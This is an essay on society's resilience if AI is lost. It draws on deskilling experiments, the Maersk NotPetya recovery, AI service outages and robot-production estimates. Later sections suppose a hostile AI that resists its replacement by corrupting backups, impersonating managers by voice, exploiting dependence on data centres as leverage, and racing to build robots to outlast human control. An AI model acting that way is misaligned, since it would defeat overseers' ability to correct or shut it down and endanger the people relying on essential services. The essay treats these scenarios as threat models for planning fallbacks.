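Shen and Tamkin, researchers working with Anthropic, ran the clearest experiment on novices, reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They recruited 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several tasks at once, and randomly gave half of them an AI assistant. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged about 50 per cent on the quiz and the others about 67 per cent, though the paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. The AI group was not significantly faster at the tasks.

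The largest gap was in debugging. The programmers without AI had made more mistakes during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them how. In the AI group, the four people who had the assistant write all their code averaged 39 per cent on the quiz, while the seven who asked it only conceptual questions averaged 65 per cent. They chose these methods themselves, so the better learners may have been the ones who chose to ask conceptual questions.

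During early trials of the experiment, about a third of the programmers in one group assigned to work without AI used it anyway. In the next trial, a quarter did so despite stricter instructions. The researchers had to switch to another recruitment platform and watch screen recordings.

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) reported larger experiments with 1,222 people in total. In one, participants solved fraction problems for about ten minutes, with or without an AI assistant, then did three more alone. The AI group solved 57 per cent of these and the other group 73 per cent. But the researchers excluded anyone who got fewer than three of the earlier problems right, and weak participants in the AI group could meet that threshold by copying answers. This rule and an attention check removed 41 of the 163 people in the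 group without AI and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group.

A second experiment fixed this by testing everyone before the AI was available. The gap shrank to 71 per cent against 77 per cent but remained statistically significant. People don't forget fractions in ten minutes, and participants earned $3.40 however many problems they solved, so the experiment probably measured a loss of effort more than a loss of skill. People rebuilding essential services would presumably try harder.

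Longer studies give more reason for concern. *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026) reviews a field experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students. Students with unrestricted access to a GPT-4 tutor got practice grades 48 per cent higher than students without AI, but scored 17 per cent lower on an exam taken without the tutor. A version of the tutor that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?* describes a study in which chess students who could ask AI for help whenever they liked learned less, and the gap remained weeks after the training ended.

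The review also covers an experiment with 133 patent lawyers at 11 firms. Junior lawyers' drafts improved the most while they had AI. Three months later, the lawyers had to mark up a document without it. The senior lawyers who had used AI did better than those who had not. Among the juniors, those who had used AI did no better on average than those who had not, so their earlier improvement had not carried over. But they did no worse either, unlike the students.

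In other experiments, people learned from AI. In *Experimental evidence on the learning impact of generative AI* (2026), Contractor and Reyes gave university students ordinary AI tools while they studied an unfamiliar topic. These students scored higher on tests taken without AI, and the gain lasted at least a week. Lira (2025) found that people who had practised writing with AI did better on a test a day later. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (2025), Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues found that doctors who trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies than those who trained without it, but the study included only six doctors.

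How people use AI seems to explain much of the disagreement. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports that, in an experiment with logic puzzles, later skill depended more on how much people still reasoned for themselves than on how often they asked for help. Schools and employers could therefore design AI tools that teach. But a company that pays for AI to finish work faster has little reason to choose a tool that makes its staff do more of the work, so the kind of use that weakens skills may be more common in offices than in classrooms.

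### Occupations that disappear

No experiment can show what happens when an occupation disappears, because employers would have to stop hiring for decades. If people worked for 40 years, left only by retiring, and were evenly spread in age, a profession that stopped recruiting would lose a quarter of its members in ten years and half in twenty. Layoffs would shrink it faster, but many of the people laid off could return.

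How long recovery takes depends on whether people are out of practice or never learned the skill. Experts who are out of practice retain most of what they learned. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, describes the remedy for them as simple in principle: restoring the practice that AI took away. Novices need the full training, which takes years for a surgeon or an engineer, but they can learn from existing experts.

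How quickly a country could rebuild a lost occupation after AI fails depends heavily on how many experts remain, because they would first have to train more teachers. Suppose a country needs 10,000 experts and has 100 left, and each can train four people in two years. If every trainee then becomes a teacher, the country would have 500 experts after two years, 2,500 after four and 12,500 after six. During those six years, the experts would also have to do the occupation's usual work. With 2,000 experts left instead of 100, the same method would reach 10,000 in two years.

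### Why retraining might be fast

There is a strong case that a society could recover these skills in time. People who had lost their jobs to AI would be available at once, like the unemployed Americans of 1940, and many would have done the work before AI took it over. People also usually relearn things faster than they first learned them, as the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus showed with memory experiments in the 1880s. The Norwegian doctors' results fit this, since the doctors showed no significant loss of skill after AI was removed.

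Textbooks, manuals and old software preserve much of what people would need to know. People who already have related skills can learn quickly from written instructions. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the programmers without AI had only short descriptions and examples to learn from, and after about half an hour they could answer two-thirds of the questions about a library that was new to them.

Workers may also have learned from AI before losing it. Riva and colleagues review a study of 5,172 customer-support agents at one company. Agents given an AI assistant resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour, and they kept part of this gain when the assistant stopped working. The company had trained the assistant on its best agents' messages, so the other agents may have learned their methods from it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* adds that research on earlier technologies mostly gives little reason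 to expect deskilling.

American war factories also trained huge numbers of novices. They split a craftsman's job into small operations, so a new worker could learn in weeks to do one of them on a machine that someone more skilled had set up. The government's Training Within Industry programme taught supervisors, in ten-hour courses, how to break a job into steps and teach each one. The British ventilator makers did something similar in 2020. A society that lost AI could likewise replace it with many people who each knew little and did a small part of the work, so not everyone would need to be an expert.

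### Who designed the jobs and taught the novices

This kind of training depended on people who already knew the whole job, because someone has to know which steps a novice can safely do, in what order, and what a mistake looks like. Training Within Industry taught supervisors how to teach but assumed they already understood the work. The car companies relied on their own engineers for this knowledge, and the ventilator makers on Penlon's small engineering team.

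The ventilator effort also suggests that a few experts can be enough. If one expert can direct 50 trainees, an industry of 10,000 workers needs only about 200 experts. Keeping 200 people in practice would be fairly cheap, and a country that did so could probably rebuild routine work quickly.

But some jobs are hard to divide. A nurse in intensive care has to notice how a patient's breathing, heart and drugs affect each other, and a controller on a power grid has to keep track of the whole network. A manager who split either job among 50 novices would still need someone to combine their work.

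People who rely on automation may lose the same skills an expert would need to organize novices. In Casner's study, pilots could still control the aircraft by hand but lost track of where they were. In Shen and Tamkin's study, programmers did worst at finding errors. Both studies were small, but if the pattern is general, workers would keep the simple skills that novices can learn in weeks and lose the judgement needed to direct them.

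The reply is therefore strongest in the first few years of AI dependence and gets weaker as former workers retire, unless younger people have learned the work. The patent lawyers show how younger people could fail to learn it without anyone noticing. A firm would see better drafts from everyone, and its senior lawyers would still be good without AI, but its juniors would have gained no skill from drafting with it.

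Written knowledge has a similar limit, as the Stinger and Fogbank cases showed. If AI systems also write an organization's manuals, perhaps no one has ever checked whether a person can follow them.

### What nobody has measured

No study has measured whether a whole organization can resume its work after years of delegating it to AI. Riva and colleagues note that most of the evidence covers individuals over minutes to weeks, and that researchers have only inferred the effects on organizations. The support agents are the closest case, but they answered customers themselves throughout, while AI suggested what to write.

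An organization could do much worse than its individual members. Suppose a task passes through ten people in turn, each of whom gets it right 99 per cent of the time. The whole task goes right about 90 per cent of the time (0.99^10). If each person slips to 95 per cent, that falls to about 60 per cent (0.95^10). Good managers would add checks to catch mistakes, but they would need staff who could recognize them. Colleagues can also cover for each other, so an organization might do better than this calculation implies.

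*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes a study that would come closer. Researchers would measure several teams' skill, give them a checking tool in random order, and later remove it in controlled tests. Because some teams would have had the tool longer than others, the researchers could see whether unaided performance fell with longer use. The paper says nobody has yet measured how people's unaided ability to detect errors changes over the long run, and it calls for studies of how long people take to recover it.

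Even that study would test teams on only one recurring task. A hospital that lost AI would have to restore its staffing, pharmacy, laboratories and operating lists at the same time, while its suppliers were trying to restore their own operations. It could estimate part of its recovery time sooner by having one ward work without AI for a week each year and timing how long the staff took to return to their old pace.

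## Outages and scenarios: coordination and time after a sudden loss of AI

If a hospital ward practised working without AI for a week, its pharmacy, laboratory and suppliers would still be using it. If the ward and all of these lost AI together, someone would have to decide who got the remaining staff and computers, and patients would need treatment in the meantime. The argument from past mobilizations therefore holds only if people still have the necessary skills, can coordinate their efforts and have enough time.

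### What coordinators did in earlier emergencies

Coordinators mostly did four jobs in the earlier cases, and AI could come to do much of each.

| Job | Earlier example | What a society might lose with its AI |
|---|---|---|
| Finding capacity | War Production Board staff searched typewriter and laundry-machine factories for usable tools | Up-to-date knowledge of who can do what |
| Setting priorities | The Controlled Materials Plan gave each agency a fixed amount of metal | Forecasts of need and records of use |
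| Moving materials | Six military logisticians dealt with shortages in the vaccine supply chain | Routing, ordering and stock control |
| Settling conflicts | The Office of War Mobilization refereed between agencies | Reliable information for the people who decide |

In 1942 the United States was short of weapons and metal, but officials could still plan on paper. A society that had given its clerical and planning work to AI could lose the systems it used for coordination just when it needed them. For example, a freight company would want to find former dispatchers to replace its routing system, but the only staff records might be in another system that had just failed.

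The number of decisions could also overwhelm people. Suppose AI at a port settles 5,000 clashes a day over berths, cranes and lorries, and the staff can settle 500 by telephone. If the port tries to work as before, 4,500 clashes a day go unsettled. But managers could reduce the number of decisions by serving ships in order of arrival and giving each haulage company a fixed hour. Such rules waste some capacity but need very little information. American officials also used crude rules during the war, such as the 35-mile-an-hour speed limit and the ban on making civilian cars.

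People can therefore start with simple coordination and improve it. This approach suits ports and warehouses better than power grids, where supply must match demand every second.

### Maersk after NotPetya

In June 2017, the Danish shipping company Maersk lost its computer systems to NotPetya, malware that spread through company networks and scrambled their data. iTnews' *Maersk had to reinstall all IT systems after NotPetya infection* quotes Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, as saying at Davos the following January that the company had "no IT" and worked manually for ten days. During those ten days, technicians installed 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications, a job he would normally have expected to take six months.

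When the cyberattack hit Maersk, one of its ships was docking somewhere every 15 minutes. Staff still handled 80 per cent of the usual volume by hand, according to SecurityWeek, which puts the cost of the attack at $250–300 million. The staff relied first on their own knowledge and then on a fresh installation of the same software.

The ten days may not cover the whole recovery. According to Deloitte's *Delivering sustainable transformation*, more than 130 Deloitte staff helped Maersk rebuild its "entire technology estate" in five weeks. Snabe and Deloitte both had reasons to make the work sound impressive, and their figures may cover different amounts of it. Either way, Maersk recovered much faster than its chairman would have thought possible beforehand.

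Maersk is a good parallel because it lost coordination but kept its equipment. BTW Media's *The day global shipping lost its digital memory* reports that the company never lost control of its ships, while its systems for booking, cargo information and terminal gates failed. But Maersk's employees had been doing the work themselves with the help of software, so they still understood it. The company could also buy computers and hire consultants from companies that were working normally. It was also lucky that one copy of the servers controlling who could log in survived the attack. Andy Greenberg reported in *Wired* in 2018 that this copy was in Ghana, where a power cut had disconnected it.

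The share of its work that Maersk could do by hand mattered as much as the length of the outage. A company that works at 80 per cent for ten days falls two days behind. If it can then run at 110 per cent of its usual rate, it catches up in 20 days. If Maersk had managed only 20 per cent by hand, it would have fallen eight days behind and needed 80 days to catch up, and many customers would have left.

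### Italian programmers without ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on privacy grounds at the start of April 2023, and the service returned on 28 April. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, used the ban to study how programmers worked without ChatGPT. They compared over 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France who used GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code.

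Programmers who listed an employer or other organization normally had about a 2.4 per cent chance of releasing a finished version of some software on a given day. In Italy, that chance fell by 1.2 percentage points, or half, on the first two working days of the ban. There was no significant effect over the next three working days.

The 50 per cent figure is very uncertain. Releases are rare, and the standard error of 0.5 points is compatible with a fall of anywhere from about 10 to 90 per cent. The ban had no clear effect on the programmers' total activity, or on people who listed no organization. *Beyond Code* (2025) gives a milder estimate, that productivity at first fell by 8.7 per cent. A later version of the Italian study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), found that less experienced programmers produced more and better code without ChatGPT.

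Many Italians seem to have kept using ChatGPT despite the ban. Google searches for virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose after the ban, and so did use of the anonymity network Tor. Kreitmeir and Raschky suspect that programmers released less software partly because they spent time getting around the block. The quick recovery is therefore weak evidence that people can work without AI. The evidence is also weak because ChatGPT had existed for only four months, so nobody had used it long enough to forget how to program.

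### Outages and withdrawals in 2025 and 2026

AI services fail often but usually briefly. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, catalogued 5,868 incidents at 30 providers of AI and related computer services from January 2025 to October 2026. Of these, 709 were disruptions at AI model companies that affected software developers and lasted between an hour and a day, with an average of 3.6 hours.

Users can often switch to a rival during an outage if the rival is still working. OpenAI's disruptions added up to 887 hours, about 5.7 per cent of the 22 months, and Anthropic's to 838 hours, about 5.4 per cent. If the two companies' disruptions were independent, they would have overlapped about 0.3 per cent of the time, or roughly 48 hours. Shared causes would increase the overlap. Among the few incidents with a stated cause, 27 per cent came from a cloud company the AI provider relied on and 19 per cent from overload,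 which a rush of users from a failed rival could make worse.

On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had outages at the same time. Tiwari (2026), in *Global AI Blackout*, reports more than 35,000 American complaints about ChatGPT alone. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* reports that the companies had found no common cause, so the timing may have been a coincidence.

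Older software can fail too. Microsoft's email and office programs were down for thousands of users for more than five hours on 12 November 2026 (Varghese, Mehraj and Kalia, 2026, *Microsoft outage drags on for hours, disrupting Outlook, Teams for thousands*). OpenAI's and Anthropic's tools for reaching those programs also stopped working properly, and the truck maker Workhorse postponed its quarterly results by four days. Claude had two outages the next day, each lasting two to two and a half hours, though Anthropic did not blame Microsoft for them (Hindustan Times' *Claude suffers two outages in one day*).

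Wu also measured how an outage affects people who trade automatically on the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, which publicly records their trades and the new programs they release. On the day of an eight-hour AI disruption, about a third fewer accounts than usual released a new trading program. Over four days the shortfall was about 15 per cent. Programs already running kept trading at their normal rate.

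Those programs react within milliseconds and a cloud AI model takes seconds to answer, so the traders were using AI to write software, not to make each trade. A society that mostly used AI in that way would keep its software after losing the AI, and problems would build up slowly as the software needed changes. A port that asked an AI where to put every container would have to stop or improvise immediately. Ethereum's records do not show whether the traders switched to another AI or waited.

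The longest recent loss of a leading model came from a government order. On 12 June 2026 the United States barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. and disabled both models for everyone because it could not check users' nationality (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). The models returned 19 days later, on 1 July (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). All of Anthropic's other models stayed available, so the obvious fallback was a slightly older AI from the same company.

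In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten frequent users of language models in South Korea to avoid them for four working days. The participants returned to search engines and asked other people for help, which some found more useful than AI. They also accepted rougher writing, worked overtime and put tasks off. One student said she would not have joined the study in a week when she had a coding assignment. Postponing work was easy because participants knew they could use AI again after four days.

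### How long essential services can wait

Replacement times varied in the earlier cases. Britain produced its first new ventilators in about four weeks, but most took three months. The first Covid-19 vaccine came eleven months after the publication of the virus's genetic code. Restarting Stinger production took about 30 months, and American war production took between 23 and 42 months to peak, depending on the starting date.

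People have lived through long interruptions of essential services, though none of the following involved AI.

| Service | Interruption | Length | How people managed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | Irish bank closures, 1970 | About six and a half months | Cash, and cheques that shops and pubs accepted on trust |
| Hospitals | Ransomware attack on Ireland's health service, 2021 | About four months until nearly all systems were back | Pen and paper, with many cancelled appointments |
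| Power | Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria, 2017–18 | About 11 months for the last customers | Generators and repair crews from outside |
| Food distribution | British fuel blockades, September 2000 | About a week | Stocks already in shops and warehouses |

The Irish bank closures support the argument best. The economy kept going because publicans and shopkeepers knew their customers well enough to judge whose cheques were good. That solution would be harder to copy in a large city where few people carry cash.

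Losing power or food supplies is more worrying. Researchers at George Washington University estimated that Puerto Rico had nearly 3,000 more deaths than normal in the months after the hurricane. The lack of electricity was only one cause, but the estimate shows how deadly waiting can be even when a rich country is sending help. During the fuel blockades, the supermarket chain Sainsbury's warned that it could run out of food within days.

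How long a society can wait depends on its stocks and on how much it can still produce without AI. Let S be the stock of some essential good, m the minimum that people need each month, and f the amount that the fallback methods supply. If f is less than m, the stock lasts for

S ÷ (m − f) months.

Suppose people normally use 100 units a month and could survive on 60.

| Stock | Fallback supplies 50 units a month | Fallback supplies 20 units a month |
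|---|---|---|
| One week (25 units) | 2.5 months | About 19 days |
| One month (100 units) | 10 months | 2.5 months |

Even in the best of these cases, the stock runs out before a replacement arrives, if the replacement takes as long as the vaccine did. But if the fallback supplies 60 units, people can wait indefinitely for the permanent replacement. Raising the fallback from 50 to 60 therefore helps more than cutting the replacement time from three years to one.

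These sums treat the minimum as fixed, although people can reduce it for a while by rationing. They also don't apply to services with little or no stock. A power company has little stored electricity to draw on, so its fallback has to meet the minimum almost at once.

### One AI, every AI, or an AI that resists

How hard the coordination would be depends on what exactly had failed.

If one company's AI fails, other providers can take over some of its work, but perhaps not much. Suppose three providers each serve a third of the demand, and each has 10 per cent spare capacity. When one fails, the other two can absorb only a fifth of its work, so someone has to decide which users to serve first. A government with a list of essential users could do that within hours, whereas companies left to themselves would probably serve whoever paid most or already had a contract.

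If every AI system stopped, perhaps because governments no longer trusted any of them, people would have to use older software and their own skills. Ordinary computers, telephones and power lines would still work, as they did for the companies that helped Maersk. The loss might also be temporary. Experts could test the models one at a time and bring back the safest for the most urgent work, so people might have to wait months for testing rather than the years needed to retrain a profession.

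The hardest case is an AI that stays active and works against the people replacing it. NotPetya is a limited example. BTW Media reports that it stole passwords and spread in several ways, so fixing one weakness was not enough, and that Maersk shut down extra systems as a precaution. NotPetya followed fixed instructions, but a capable AI could corrupt the backups months before anyone suspected it, or attack when the most experienced engineers were away. It could also imitate a manager's voice on the telephone, which would undermine manual coordination because people working by telephone have to trust the person on the other end.

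People would have some advantages in that fight. AI needs electricity and data centres, and technicians can cut the power to a building without using a computer. Doing so would cause serious harm if the same data centres were running hospitals and payments, and this dependence would give AI leverage. A society with a working fallback could cut the power sooner. The June 2026 order shows that a company can withdraw a model within hours, though in that case the company cooperated and the model did not resist.

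### Using the same factories to build robots

An AI that wanted to do without people would need robots, and writers who worry about this also point to Detroit. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Benjamin Todd starts from the car companies' wartime switch to aircraft and tanks. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, at roughly 1,500 kilograms each:

90 million × 1,500 kg = 135 billion kg a year.

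He puts a humanoid robot at 80 kilograms and assumes that converted plants would be half as efficient:

(135 billion ÷ 80) × 0.5 ≈ 840 million robots a year.

He rounds this to a billion and thinks the world could perhaps get there in under five years once robots can do human work. He calculates that without the car factories, it would take 17 years, starting from 10,000 robots a year and doubling production every year. He also guesses that superintelligent AI could make the growth two to ten times faster.

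Weight is a poor guide to what a factory can make, and Denain and Rivière (2026) counted parts instead in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* A humanoid robot needs 20 to 40 precision gearboxes called reducers, and the world's current supply of two types of reducer would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. They also found that retooling an American car plant takes 6 to 10 months, and that building a new factory in most Western countries takes two years or more.

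Denain and Rivière made their own comparison with wartime production, including that of American fighters, which had been growing by a factor of 1.25 a year before the demand shock and grew by a factor of 2.8 a year after it. If demand for robots surged at the end of 2027, similar accelerations would bring humanoid production to between 10 and 30 million a year by the end of 2030. After allowing for factories and reducers, they regard 1.5 to 3 million as clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million as plausible. These figures are far below Todd's billion, though they cover only three years of growth under ordinary human managers. A speaker in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* is more cautious still and expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion robots.

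Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) estimates that a fully automated robot economy could at first double in size in about a year, although its appendix also says "a few years". It mentions the reuse of existing factories only in passing. Its main calculation starts from the fact that American manufacturers own about $5.4 of equipment and buildings for every $2.6 of value they add in a year, so they could reproduce their own capital in roughly two years. It then shortens this time to allow for better management by AI. The paper also says explicitly that the faster robots multiply, the sooner AI could overthrow humanity.

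Detroit's record also includes long delays, and a robot programme would likewise have to wait for tools, parts and working designs.

Building robots and recovering from the loss of AI need different things, however. AI could supply its own planners and engineers, so the loss of human skills would not slow it down much, but people trying to recover would be short of those skills. A robot workforce also needs a great many new factories, whereas a hospital that goes back to manual scheduling needs hardly any. Detroit's record is therefore more relevant to building robots than to recovering from the loss of AI.

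The advantage goes to whichever side can do without the other first. Suppose people could restore essential services without AI in 12 months, while AI needed 36 months to build enough robots to replace human workers. For the 24 months in between, AI would still depend on people who no longer needed it. If lost skills stretched the recovery to 48 months and AI management cut the robot programme to 18, AI would have the advantage for 30 months. AI might also get a head start, because companies would be buying robots for commercial reasons long before any conflict, while recovery would begin only after something had gone wrong.

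### Keeping a fallback ready

The best reply to these worries is that a sensible society would never depend on a single AI for coordination. It would keep some AI systems that experts had tested thoroughly, working older software, and staff who practised doing the work by hand. There is some evidence for each of these fallbacks. In June 2026, users who lost two of Anthropic's models still had the others, and Maersk's staff kept most of its cargo moving by hand until they could reinstall the old software. Combining fallbacks also helps, since a simple, trusted scheduling program could make a few hundred experienced dispatchers as useful as several thousand working on paper.

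Practising for a loss of AI could reduce output only slightly. If a hospital works without AI for one week a year and treats 40 per cent fewer patients that week, it loses about 0.8 per cent of its annual output (0.4 ÷ 52). It could lose less by practising one ward at a time. The hospital would then know how well its fallback works and could compare that with the minimum its patients need.

Making the fallbacks independent is harder. A second AI is little use if it runs on the same cloud service as the first, and any copy that a hostile AI could have reached may be unsafe. A government would have to choose its trusted systems before the emergency, store copies offline and check them from time to time, because nobody could test them properly in the first week of a crisis. It would also have to judge whether an AI was trustworthy, which people may not know how to do reliably. Older software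 and manual procedures avoid this problem, so they are the safer fallback against a hostile AI, even though they get less done.

Competition would discourage these exercises, because a company that gives up 0.8 per cent of its output every year for an emergency that may never come will be tempted to stop, particularly if its rivals already have. Governments could make the exercises compulsory, as many already do with tests of hospitals' emergency generators. In some exercises, a hospital, its suppliers, the local power company and the bank that handles its payments would all have to work without AI in the same week, since a ward that copes well without its own AI may still be relying on theirs.
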